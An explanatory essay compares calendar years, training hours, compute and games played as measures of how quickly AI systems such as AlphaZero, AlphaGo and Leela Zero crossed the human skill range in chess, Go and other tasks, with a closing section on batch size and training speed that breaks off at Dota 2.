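# Calendar time, training time and compute as measures of how fast AI crosses the human skill range

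## Five ways to measure how fast AI crossed the human range

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI company. It learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues announced the result in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

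AI took four hours, decades or millions of games to master chess, depending on the measure. AlphaZero did it in four hours of training. The research field took decades, since chess programs played at beginner level in the 1950s and overtook the best human players about half a century later, well before AlphaZero existed. Measured by practice, AlphaZero needed millions of games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

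People who study the future of AI disagree about whether machines will pass human ability gradually or in a sudden jump, and they often argue from figures like these. Partly because of that disagreement, the research group AI Impacts studied the history of ships, explosives and chess programs, among other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also justifies the work on practical grounds, because the answer affects which research and precautions are worth pursuing now.

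### The human range and the Elo scale

The human range in a task runs from the skill of a beginner to that of the best human. AI crosses the range when it progresses from beginner level to above the best human. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the beginner at a rating of about 800 and the best human at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record rating. It dates the crossing from 1957 to 2006, about 49 years.

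Those ratings are on the Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. The world chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to it. FIDE's current regulations (2023) also give 0.76 for a 200-point lead, but they give 0.92 for a 400-point lead, where the formula gives 0.91.

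The human range in chess is 2,082 Elo points wide. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that a beginner would score one point against Carlsen in roughly 160,000 games. Nobody has tested this, and FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.0 once the gap exceeds 735 points. Ratings at the two ends of the scale are linked through the many players in between, who each play opponents of similar strength.

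A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and it shifts with the conditions of play. In a 2017 match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, for a score of 0.64, which the formula turns into a lead of about 100 points. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, with Stockfish on different hardware. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 0.57 and a lead of about 52 points. Both papers note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale.

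Deciding when AI has passed the best humans also takes care. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating, and AI Impacts does not date the crossing from it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on an online strategy game, bases its use of "superhuman" on a longer record. Its agent came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment, and first again when the researchers recomputed the ratings by other methods. It also won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, a lead of about 180 Elo points. Against another human who shared the ladder's highest human rating, it won 32 to 18, a lead of about 100 points.

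### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. From there the program repeats a loop:

1. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of the game's result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
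2. Before each move, the search runs 800 simulations of how play might continue. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good estimated results, and moves it has not yet explored much. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, normally better than the network's own.
3. The program chooses a move from the improved probabilities. It does this for both sides until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss.
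4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates come closer to how the games actually ended. The updated network then plays the next games.

Silver and colleagues write the quantity that step 4 makes as small as possible as

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term penalises bad estimates. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and the search's, π. The last term penalises very large parameters, θ, and the constant c sets how strongly.

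In self-play, a system learns from games against itself. The program can improve without a stronger teacher because its search looks ahead and finds better moves than the network picks without searching, and the network then trains on those moves. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) compares the trained network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, with and without search, and puts the difference at around 2,000 Elo points. Plaat also attributes part of the method's speed to the order of the problems, which start easy because a weak network faces an equally weak opponent, and get harder only as the network improves.

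### The figures for the chess run

A training run turns an untrained network into a finished one in one continuous process. AlphaZero's chess run lasted 700,000 steps, each of which updated the network's parameters based on 4,096 board positions. DeepMind generated the games with 5,000 first-generation TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and trained the network on them with 64 second-generation TPUs. The program passed Stockfish after 300,000 steps, or 4 hours. The whole run took 9 hours and produced 44 million games.

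AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, spread over thousands of chips. If the rate was steady, it had played some 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish.

The 2018 paper gives the same 4 hours, 300,000 steps and 9 hours as the 2017 paper, but lists 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64. By either count, most of the chips were generating games.

AlphaZero took less than 4 hours to go from the level of a human beginner to that of a champion. The 4 hours start at random play, which is worse than a beginner's, and end at the level of Stockfish, which was already well above the best human. The comparison with Stockfish at 4 hours comes from fast games, with one second per move.

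### Five measures

The descriptions of AlphaZero so far have used years, hours and games. Computation and money complete the set.

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Years between a field's first beginner-level system and its first superhuman one | How long did researchers need? |
| Training hours | Time on the clock from the start of one training run to a given level of skill | How long did the developers wait for this system? |
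| Compute | Arithmetic operations | How much calculation did the skill take? |
| Experience | Games, moves or text that a system learned from, often converted into years of human practice | How much practice did the system need, compared with a person? |
| Money | The price of the final training run, or of everything that led to it | What did the result cost? |

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Systems differ so widely in compute that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three are a factor of 1,000.

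Compute can also measure the distance between two levels of AI ability. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a best guess that AI that could automate all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to train as AI that could readily automate 20% of them. The report then uses an economic model to estimate how soon the largest training runs would grow by that much, and the median answer is 3 years. Unlike the 10,000-fold estimate, the 3-year estimate also depends on how fast investment grows and algorithms improve.

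Training time and chip-hours can rank the same two chess programs differently. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that trained in 2.5 days on one machine with eight consumer graphics chips. That is more than six times as long as AlphaZero's run, but it took only about 480 chip-hours, against more than 45,000 for AlphaZero. However, the chips are of different kinds, and the two programs may not be equally strong. The 2.5 days also cover only the last of five training campaigns. The gains from one campaign to the next came from changes to the network's design, the generation of games and the efficiency of training, so an account of the resources the project used should include the earlier campaigns.

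### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. In its example, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

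The result depends on the measure and on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence there is weak. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if the earlier trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none if it is assumed to be hyperbolic, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

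For chess, AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlphaZero was trained during that period. AI Impacts estimated AlphaZero's 2017 rating from DeepMind's chart as just below 3500, and the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3529 in 2019, though the two ratings come from different pools of players.

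That finding is about progress plotted against years, and whether a record shows a discontinuity depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Suppose the best rating in some game has risen by 50 points a year, and each tenfold increase in compute has brought 200 points. One laboratory then uses 1,000 times as much compute as any before it and gains 600 points within a year. Plotted against years, this is an 11-year discontinuity, because 12 years of progress happened in one. The same gain is exactly on the old trend when plotted against compute, because 1,000 times the compute is three tenfold increases, at 200 points each.

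Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's chess rating against training steps. The rating climbs from random play to Stockfish's level in 300,000 steps. The chart covers a single training run, so it provides no earlier trend in calendar time for calculating how many years early AlphaZero arrived.

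## Calendar years: how long a research field took

Calendar time runs from a field's first beginner-level program to its first superhuman one, and the two programs need have nothing in common except the game. AI Impacts has timed such crossings in several games and a few other tasks. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a metric that applies to both people and machines, such as a rating, an error rate or wins in direct play.
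2. Fix a lower and an upper level on it, usually a beginner and the best human.
3. Find the first system to reach each level, and the year.
4. Subtract the earlier year from the later one.

Only the subtraction is free of judgement, as the case of Go shows.

### Go, from 1968 to 2017

Amateur Go ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, and then rise from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game begins.

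Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, for a thesis on pattern recognition. Katja Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), had no information on how well it played. To date the beginner level, she used a graph from her earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which plots rough estimates of program strength by David Fotland, author of the program The Many Faces of Go, and by the Go wiki Sensei's Library. According to these estimates, programs were above beginner level by 1987. Grace did not determine the exact year they passed it, so 1987 is the latest possible start of the crossing.

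The end date is harder to establish. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. As with Deep Blue, one match did not settle who was stronger. In October DeepMind presented a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace argued that if the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating Ke Jie in any one game, the October version would beat him more than half the time.

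The 11% follows from the Elo formula, under which the odds of winning multiply along a chain of players. The October version's odds against the May version were 89 to 11. Suppose the May version's odds against Ke Jie were only 11 to 89. Then the October version's odds against Ke Jie were

(89/11) × (11/89) = 1

which means an even contest. A player with an 11% chance per game wins three in a row about once in 750 attempts, so AlphaGo's three straight wins make a chance that low hard to believe.

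The argument depends on a lead over a related program carrying over to a human opponent, and it may not carry over fully. But other games are evidence for the same year. In January 2017 AlphaGo played top professionals online under the name Master and won all 60 games, though with short time limits, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

Subtracting 1987 from 2017 gives 30 years, and since the start may have been earlier, Grace's result is "more than 30". The British Go Association says that Zobrist's 1968 program could just beat a beginner. If the crossing started then, it took 49 years, the same as for chess. The evidence from those years is patchy. A 1971 program lost to a novice, and a 1973 program, at about 20 to 25 kyu, beat a beginner.

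### The other crossings

AI Impacts' dates for five tasks are as follows.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 | About 49 |
| Go | 1987 at the latest: better than a beginner | 2017: AlphaGo | Over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956, before 1961 at the latest: Arthur Samuel's program | 1994: Chinook | About 38, at least 33 |
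| StarCraft | 1998: programs able to beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012: AlexNet passes untrained people | 2015: a network passes a trained person | 3 |

The evidence for the early dates is weak. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec but could not find the graph's sources. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing about 56 years long. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play partly from a report that IBM's share price rose after Samuel demonstrated the program to shareholders. The end date for draughts is also debatable. Chinook became champion in 1994 after Marion Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. They had drawn all six of their games, which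 suggests that the program was about as good as the best human.

The StarCraft figure does not cover the top of the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Rick Korzekwa based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa gives the duration as about 21 years, although the dates are 20 years apart. The dates also come from different games, since AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II. Ten months after the match, DeepMind said AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). By that figure, up to one player in 500 was still at or above its level.

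ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. A person or program makes five guesses about each picture and scores if one matches the label. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, the researchers and some friends, tried the task without training. Their median error rate was 19%. AlexNet, a neural network, beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The upper human level came from a single annotator, who practised on a few hundred images and then had an error rate of 5.1%. A Microsoft network reached 4.5% in 2015, three years after AlexNet.

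Three years is much less than chess took, but the range of skill measured was also narrower. Few people practise classifying ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows what the equivalent of a chess champion would score. Because the period is so short, small choices about how to measure it make a large proportional difference. The five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%. If the weakest of them had set the lower level, the winner of the 2011 contest, which classified 74% of pictures correctly, would already have matched it, and the crossing would have taken four years instead of three.

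A later compilation, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, uses AI Impacts' template but defines the skill levels differently. For ImageNet, it treats the 5.1% error rate, which AI Impacts used as its upper level, as average human performance. It sets the beginner level at about twice that rate and "superhuman" at half of it, so the crossing runs from 2013 to 2017.

The same compilation also gives 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The period starts in 1997 with Loki, a program that played "better than average". Poker researchers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so there is little record of when the programs surpassed beginners. The period ends in 2015 with Cepheus, a program that no opponent could expect to beat in the long run, which is a higher standard than beating the best human.

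In one medical case, the difficulty comes from the choice of metric. Aysja Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looked at programs that detect an eye disease from photographs. Their accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it was better than the doctors at catching disease but worse at clearing healthy eyes. Johnson judges that programs went from just below expert level to slightly above it in about ten years, but the dates given, 1996 and 2016, are 20 years apart.

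AI Impacts' index of these studies, *Range of human performance*, last changed in October 2022 and lists no crossing by a language model.

### What the years contain

No single Go program crossed the whole human skill range. *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* describes early programs that had little more than simple rules for surrounding territory and capturing stones. The next generation, which included Goliath and HandTalk, beat them with better knowledge of attack and defence. After 2006 the leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which in its early form evaluated a move by playing out many partly random continuations, and AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. The 30 years therefore cover a succession of different programs, unlike AlphaZero's four hours, which cover the improvement of a single network.

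The field also had idle stretches. Each year the Ing Foundation of Taiwan matched the best program against trainee professionals and offered a prize for the first win at each smaller handicap. computer-go.info's *Human-Computer Go Challenges* lists the results. Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991. No program won another prize until 1995, when HandTalk won at 15 and 13 stones at the same event. HandTalk won at 11 stones in 1997, and no program ever won the prize at nine.

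Hardware improved throughout, but how much it helped Go programs varied. Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for around half of that gain. In the middle of the range, doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program at half the power. But from about 2000 to 2006, extra power did little for the leading programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use extra power to look further ahead, but Go programs could not until Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

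Research effort varied even more. Individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of the Go programs in Grace's 2013 report. Large companies then put substantial resources into the game. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on two-core laptops, and eleven months later AlphaGo used 1,202 processors. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and StarCraft's publisher announced their project in November 2016. DeepMind's publicly announced work therefore covers only about the last two of the 20 years.

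Finally, the record of skill has gaps that no later research can fill. Fotland warned Grace that early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so never got ratings. Even a well-documented result can mislead, because people learn a program's weaknesses. In 1995 HandTalk, with a 13-stone handicap, beat two of three young players of about 6 dan, which suggests a strength of around 8 kyu. Three years later an amateur of only 5 kyu, who had studied the program over many games, gave it a handicap of at least 17 stones and won. That suggests 22 kyu or worse, although the amateur played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Both estimates are stronger than 30 kyu, so the program had passed a starting line at beginner level on either one. If the starting line were 10 kyu, it would have passed only on the first estimate.

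### Moving the starting line

In Go, the number of years depends more on the starting point than on any of these uncertainties. Every count in the table ends in 2017, while the starting point moves up through the amateur ranks. Zen was a leading program of the time, and its ranks come from KGS, an online Go server.

| Starting line | Year reached | Years to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Just beats a beginner (Zobrist's program) | 1968 | 49 |
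| Better than a beginner (Grace's date) | 1987 at the latest | Over 30 |
| 3 dan, a strong amateur (Zen) | 2010 | 7 |
| 6 dan (Zen, in fast games) | 2012 | 5 |
| Wins one game of a match against a 6-dan German champion (Crazy Stone) | 2014 | 3 |
| Beats a professional without a handicap (AlphaGo) | 2015 | 2 |

Moving the start from beginner to strong amateur (3 dan) cuts the crossing from more than 30 years to seven. If a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur, as computer-go.info assumes, only six of the 38 ranks between 30 kyu and the top are above 3 dan. So the last seven years cover about a sixth of the ranks and between a seventh and a quarter of the time, depending on whether the full crossing took 49 years or 30.

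The choice of starting point can make the same history seem slow or sudden. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap, to beating everyone, but six months to go from never having beaten a professional to being world champion. Both periods end with AlphaGo's victories.

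Moving the end date has less effect in Go, where the crossing is a year shorter if it ends with AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The effect is larger in chess, where ending with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the end at 2005, with the program Shredder 9. That date and AI Impacts' 2006 both come from the Swedish rating list, which tracks programs on personal computers and so leaves out purpose-built machines like Deep Blue.

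AI Impacts has itself published different durations. *The range of human intelligence* gives roughly 40 years for chess, because it starts from a rating of 1300 instead of 800, and around 25 years for Go, based on a 2013 graph that ends before AlphaGo. A duration in years is therefore hard to interpret without the starting and ending skill levels.

### How much warning people get

Governments and employers have to respond to AI in calendar time. A year when the laboratory is idle gives them as much time to respond as a busy one, and it makes no difference to them whether one program or twenty crossed the human skill range. Calendar time is therefore useful to them, even though it mixes too many causes to be a good measure of how fast a machine learns.

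Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, disputed the idea that AI would pass quickly from ordinary human ability to Einstein's, pointing out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that the width of the range matters because it determines the time between AI that can affect the economy and AI that could threaten human survival. The paper does not count AlphaZero's hours of self-play as the time taken to cross the range, because the first chess and Go programs to match weak human players came decades earlier.

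The time AI takes to cross the whole human range is the most warning people can get, and they get less if they don't notice the start. In March 2012 the professional Go player Takemiya Masaki lost to the program Zen after giving it a four-stone handicap. "I had no idea that computer go had come this far," he said. By then, programs had been in the human range for at least 25 years, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie only five years later.

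Secrecy can shorten the warning further. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, about six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol began. Programs had been rising through the amateur ranks for years, but anyone waiting for one to beat a professional had about six weeks' warning.

It is unclear how far these durations apply to other abilities. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games, and that the past pace would be a worse guide if AI systems began to improve themselves. Investment could also shorten a crossing. Grace expected in 2013 that AI close to human level would attract far more money than earlier algorithms had, because it would be worth so much more. Go programs had no such funding for most of their 30-year crossing.

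## Training hours: why they depend on how many chips run at once

Money buys chips, and the number of chips does much to determine how many hours a training run takes. The relation is

training time = compute / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

A chip's speed is the most operations it can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful work, since chips also spend time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a run needs 10^21 operations and uses 1,000 chips, each with a speed of 10^14 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10^16 useful operations per second, so the run takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. With 100 of these chips at the same utilisation, the same amount of compute would take nearly three days.

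### AlphaZero's four hours on one chip

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs playing the training games. That is 20,000 device-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. A single TPU would have needed about 2.3 years to play the same games. The 64 chips that trained the network add only 256 device-hours.

The figures for the whole 9-hour run allow a check. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each move during training. They do not give the length of the games, but if both sides together made 100 moves, then 44 million games took

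44,000,000 × 100 × 0.04 seconds = 176 million seconds

or about 49,000 device-hours. Counting chips instead gives 5,000 × 9 = 45,000. The two would match exactly at 92 moves a game. A typical chess game lasts 80 moves according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which would make the first figure 39,000. AlphaZero's early games were close to random play and may have run longer than that.

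The match is even closer for Go. AlphaZero played 21 million games at 200 milliseconds a move. Berner and colleagues give 150 moves as the typical length of a game, which makes 175,000 device-hours in total. The run lasted 34 hours on 5,000 chips, or 170,000 device-hours.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on the same number of chips for each of its three games, but training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 34 for Go. Go took longest largely because its bigger board meant each move needed five times as much chip time as a chess move. Training hours therefore depend on how much computation each move takes as well as how hard the game is to learn.

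Training hours also depend on which opponent the system has to beat. AlphaZero needed less than 2 hours to surpass Elmo, the champion shogi program, about half the time it needed to surpass the chess program Stockfish, although Silver and colleagues describe shogi as the harder game computationally. Stockfish was far better than the best human player, while the best shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions.

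### Two replications in Go

Two groups outside DeepMind rebuilt the method for Go. One needed about two weeks and the other more than a year.

The faster project was Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019). In its main run, 2,000 GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit neural networks) played the games and another 8 trained the network. The program was superhuman after 9 days. The full run took about 16 days and produced some 20 million games. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the network from the main run was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

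Facebook's run took about 11 times as long as AlphaZero's 34 hours, for almost the same number of games and a network of the same size. The formula shows where the factor of 11 came from:

- Facebook had 2,000 chips playing games instead of 5,000, which multiplies the time by 2.5.
- Its search ran 1,600 simulations per move instead of 800, which doubles the compute.
- The rest, a factor of about 2.3, comes from the speed of the chips and how fully the software used them.

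None of these is a difference in how fast the method learns from a game.

The slower project was Leela Zero, by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto. In October 2017 he timed a copy of the network from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, on one consumer graphics card. Each self-play move would take 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had generated 29 million games, so one card would need about 1,700 years to match them, assuming 200 moves per game. Pascutto thought that perhaps 10 people would lend their computers, which would cut the time to 170 years, or 80 with luck, which would cut it to about 20. He wrote to a mailing list for Go programmers, "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100." A member who signed as David found the estimate reasonable, but suspected that Pascutto had timed a network twice as large as necessary. He added that half the training time would be enough for professional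 strength.

In a May 2018 interview, the European Go Federation's *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), Pascutto said that volunteers began contributing to Leela Zero on 10 November 2017 and that there were generally more than 500 of them. He was sure by then that the program had surpassed humans. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a Jane Street blog post by the developer of KataGo, a later Go program, reports that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach top level.

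Five hundred machines running for six months provide about 250 machine-years, far less than 1,700. One reason for the difference is that Leela Zero started with small networks, which need less arithmetic per move, and moved to larger ones as it improved.

Pascutto also estimated that each of the 5,000 chips DeepMind used for AlphaZero was worth about four high-end graphics cards, and that his volunteer project was "probably several hundred times slower", according to SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. If it was 300 times slower, AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run would have taken the volunteers 14 months.

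The table converts the recorded runs to years on a single chip. Leela Zero is missing because its volunteers used many kinds of machines for varying lengths of time.

| Run | Chips playing games | Time on the clock | Time on one such chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess, to Stockfish's level | 5,000 TPUs | 4 hours | 2.3 years |
| AlphaZero, chess, whole run | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5.1 years |
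| AlphaZero, Go, whole run | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 years |
| ELF OpenGo, to superhuman play | 2,000 GPUs | 9 days | 49 years |
| ELF OpenGo, whole run | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | 88 years |

Other accounts give different totals for the same projects. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo, because Facebook chose its final network from a point 13 or 14 days into the run, and 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero in Go, based on a longer run in DeepMind's 2018 paper. A TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of arithmetic, so the last column adjusts for the number of chips but not their speed.

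Slow training can use computation more efficiently. Wu compared the strength of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with the self-play computation used to train each, and Leela Zero appeared to have gained more strength per unit of computation. Wu notes that a run spread over years loses less to delays and to the overhead of working in parallel. But Leela Zero's final network was also twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's, and it had learned partly from games played by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. Wu did not count the computation behind those games.

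### Why more chips stop helping

Thousands of chips can play thousands of games at once, but training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. AlphaZero ran 300,000 steps in 4 hours, or one every 48 milliseconds. With ten times as many chips, DeepMind could have generated the same games in 24 minutes. To finish training in 24 minutes as well, it would have had to complete each step in under 5 milliseconds or use fewer steps.

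The moves of a game also happen in order. This hardly matters in chess, where a self-play game lasted about 4 seconds, but it matters more in Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, where a game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, trained on games running at half normal speed, because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many at once and so produce more data per hour. At that speed a game took about an hour and a half, so the machines sent off data about once a minute during play instead of waiting for the game to end.

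Extra chips can speed up training in two ways. They can split the arithmetic of each step between them, which helps until the time spent exchanging results exceeds the time saved. They can also process more examples in each step, known as a larger batch, which may reduce the number of steps needed.

Using more chips with larger batches can greatly shorten training without reducing accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet. With 8 GPUs and batches of 256 pictures, training took 29 hours. With 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192, it took 1 hour and reached the same accuracy. Total chip time rose by only about 10%, from 232 to 256 device-hours.

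### The gradient noise scale

How much adding chips can shorten training depends on how much each example helps determine the right direction for the next step. The gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Calculating the exact gradient would require every possible example, so training estimates it by averaging over a batch of examples.

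With a small batch, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful and training needs about half as many steps. Once the batch is very large, the estimate is already close to the exact gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation per step but hardly improves the step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where one situation gives way to the other. Their argument weighs the gain from a step against its costs. The gain grows in proportion to the length of the step. One cost arises because the slope changes along the way, so a long step can overshoot. Another comes from noise, which sends part of the step in useless directions. Both costs grow with the square of the step's length, but the cost of noise shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the length with the best expected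 result gives

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

Here B is the batch size, the maximum is what a step could achieve with no noise, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplified form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It is large when the gradients from individual examples differ widely and mostly cancel out.

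If the noise scale is 10,000, a batch of 100 achieves about 1% of the maximum improvement and a batch of 200 about 2%. A batch of 10,000 achieves 50%. Doubling the batch from 100,000 to 200,000 raises this only from 91% to 95%.

### Trading data for time

Over a whole training run, the same reasoning leads to a law that connects the number of steps with the amount of data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

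A training run takes S steps and processes E examples to reach a given level of performance. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level, using enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it, using tiny batches. No run can achieve both minimums, because the closer S is to S_min, the further E must be above E_min, and vice versa.

The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. At that size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

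Suppose a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 10 million examples. Its critical batch size is 10,000, and a run at that size takes 2,000 steps and 20 million examples. The table adds two other batch sizes, assuming every step lasts one second and each chip can process 100 examples in that time.

| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples | Time on the clock | Device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
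| 1,000 | 10 | 11,000 | 11 million | 3 hours | 31 |
| 10,000 (critical) | 100 | 2,000 | 20 million | 33 minutes | 56 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 110 million | 18 minutes | 306 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes training 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times as many device-hours. The second makes it only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as many. Adding chips could not bring the time below 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) unless the steps became faster.

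The derivation rests on what McCandlish and colleagues call "many unfounded assumptions". For example, it covers only the next training step and treats the error as a simple curve. The team therefore tested it by training networks at a range of batch sizes on image, language and game tasks, adjusting the step length each time. The law fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million for Dota 2. The Dota 2 figure is a lower limit because a full set of runs on the five-a-side game would have taken too much compute. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly an order of magnitude.

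The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a training run. Extra chips may therefore do little to speed up training near the start of the human range, even if they would speed it up considerably near the top.

Harder tasks also tended to have larger noise scales. For example, the noise scale was larger for Dota 2 with full teams than for a simplified version with one player on each side. A developer with enough money can therefore use more chips at once on a harder task, so training hours need not rise in proportion to difficulty.

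### The batch-size test in Dota 2

OpenAI Five trained over ten months on batches of 1 to 3 million timesteps, the moments when the program chooses its next actions. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 1,920 timesteps, then averaged their gradients before updating the network.

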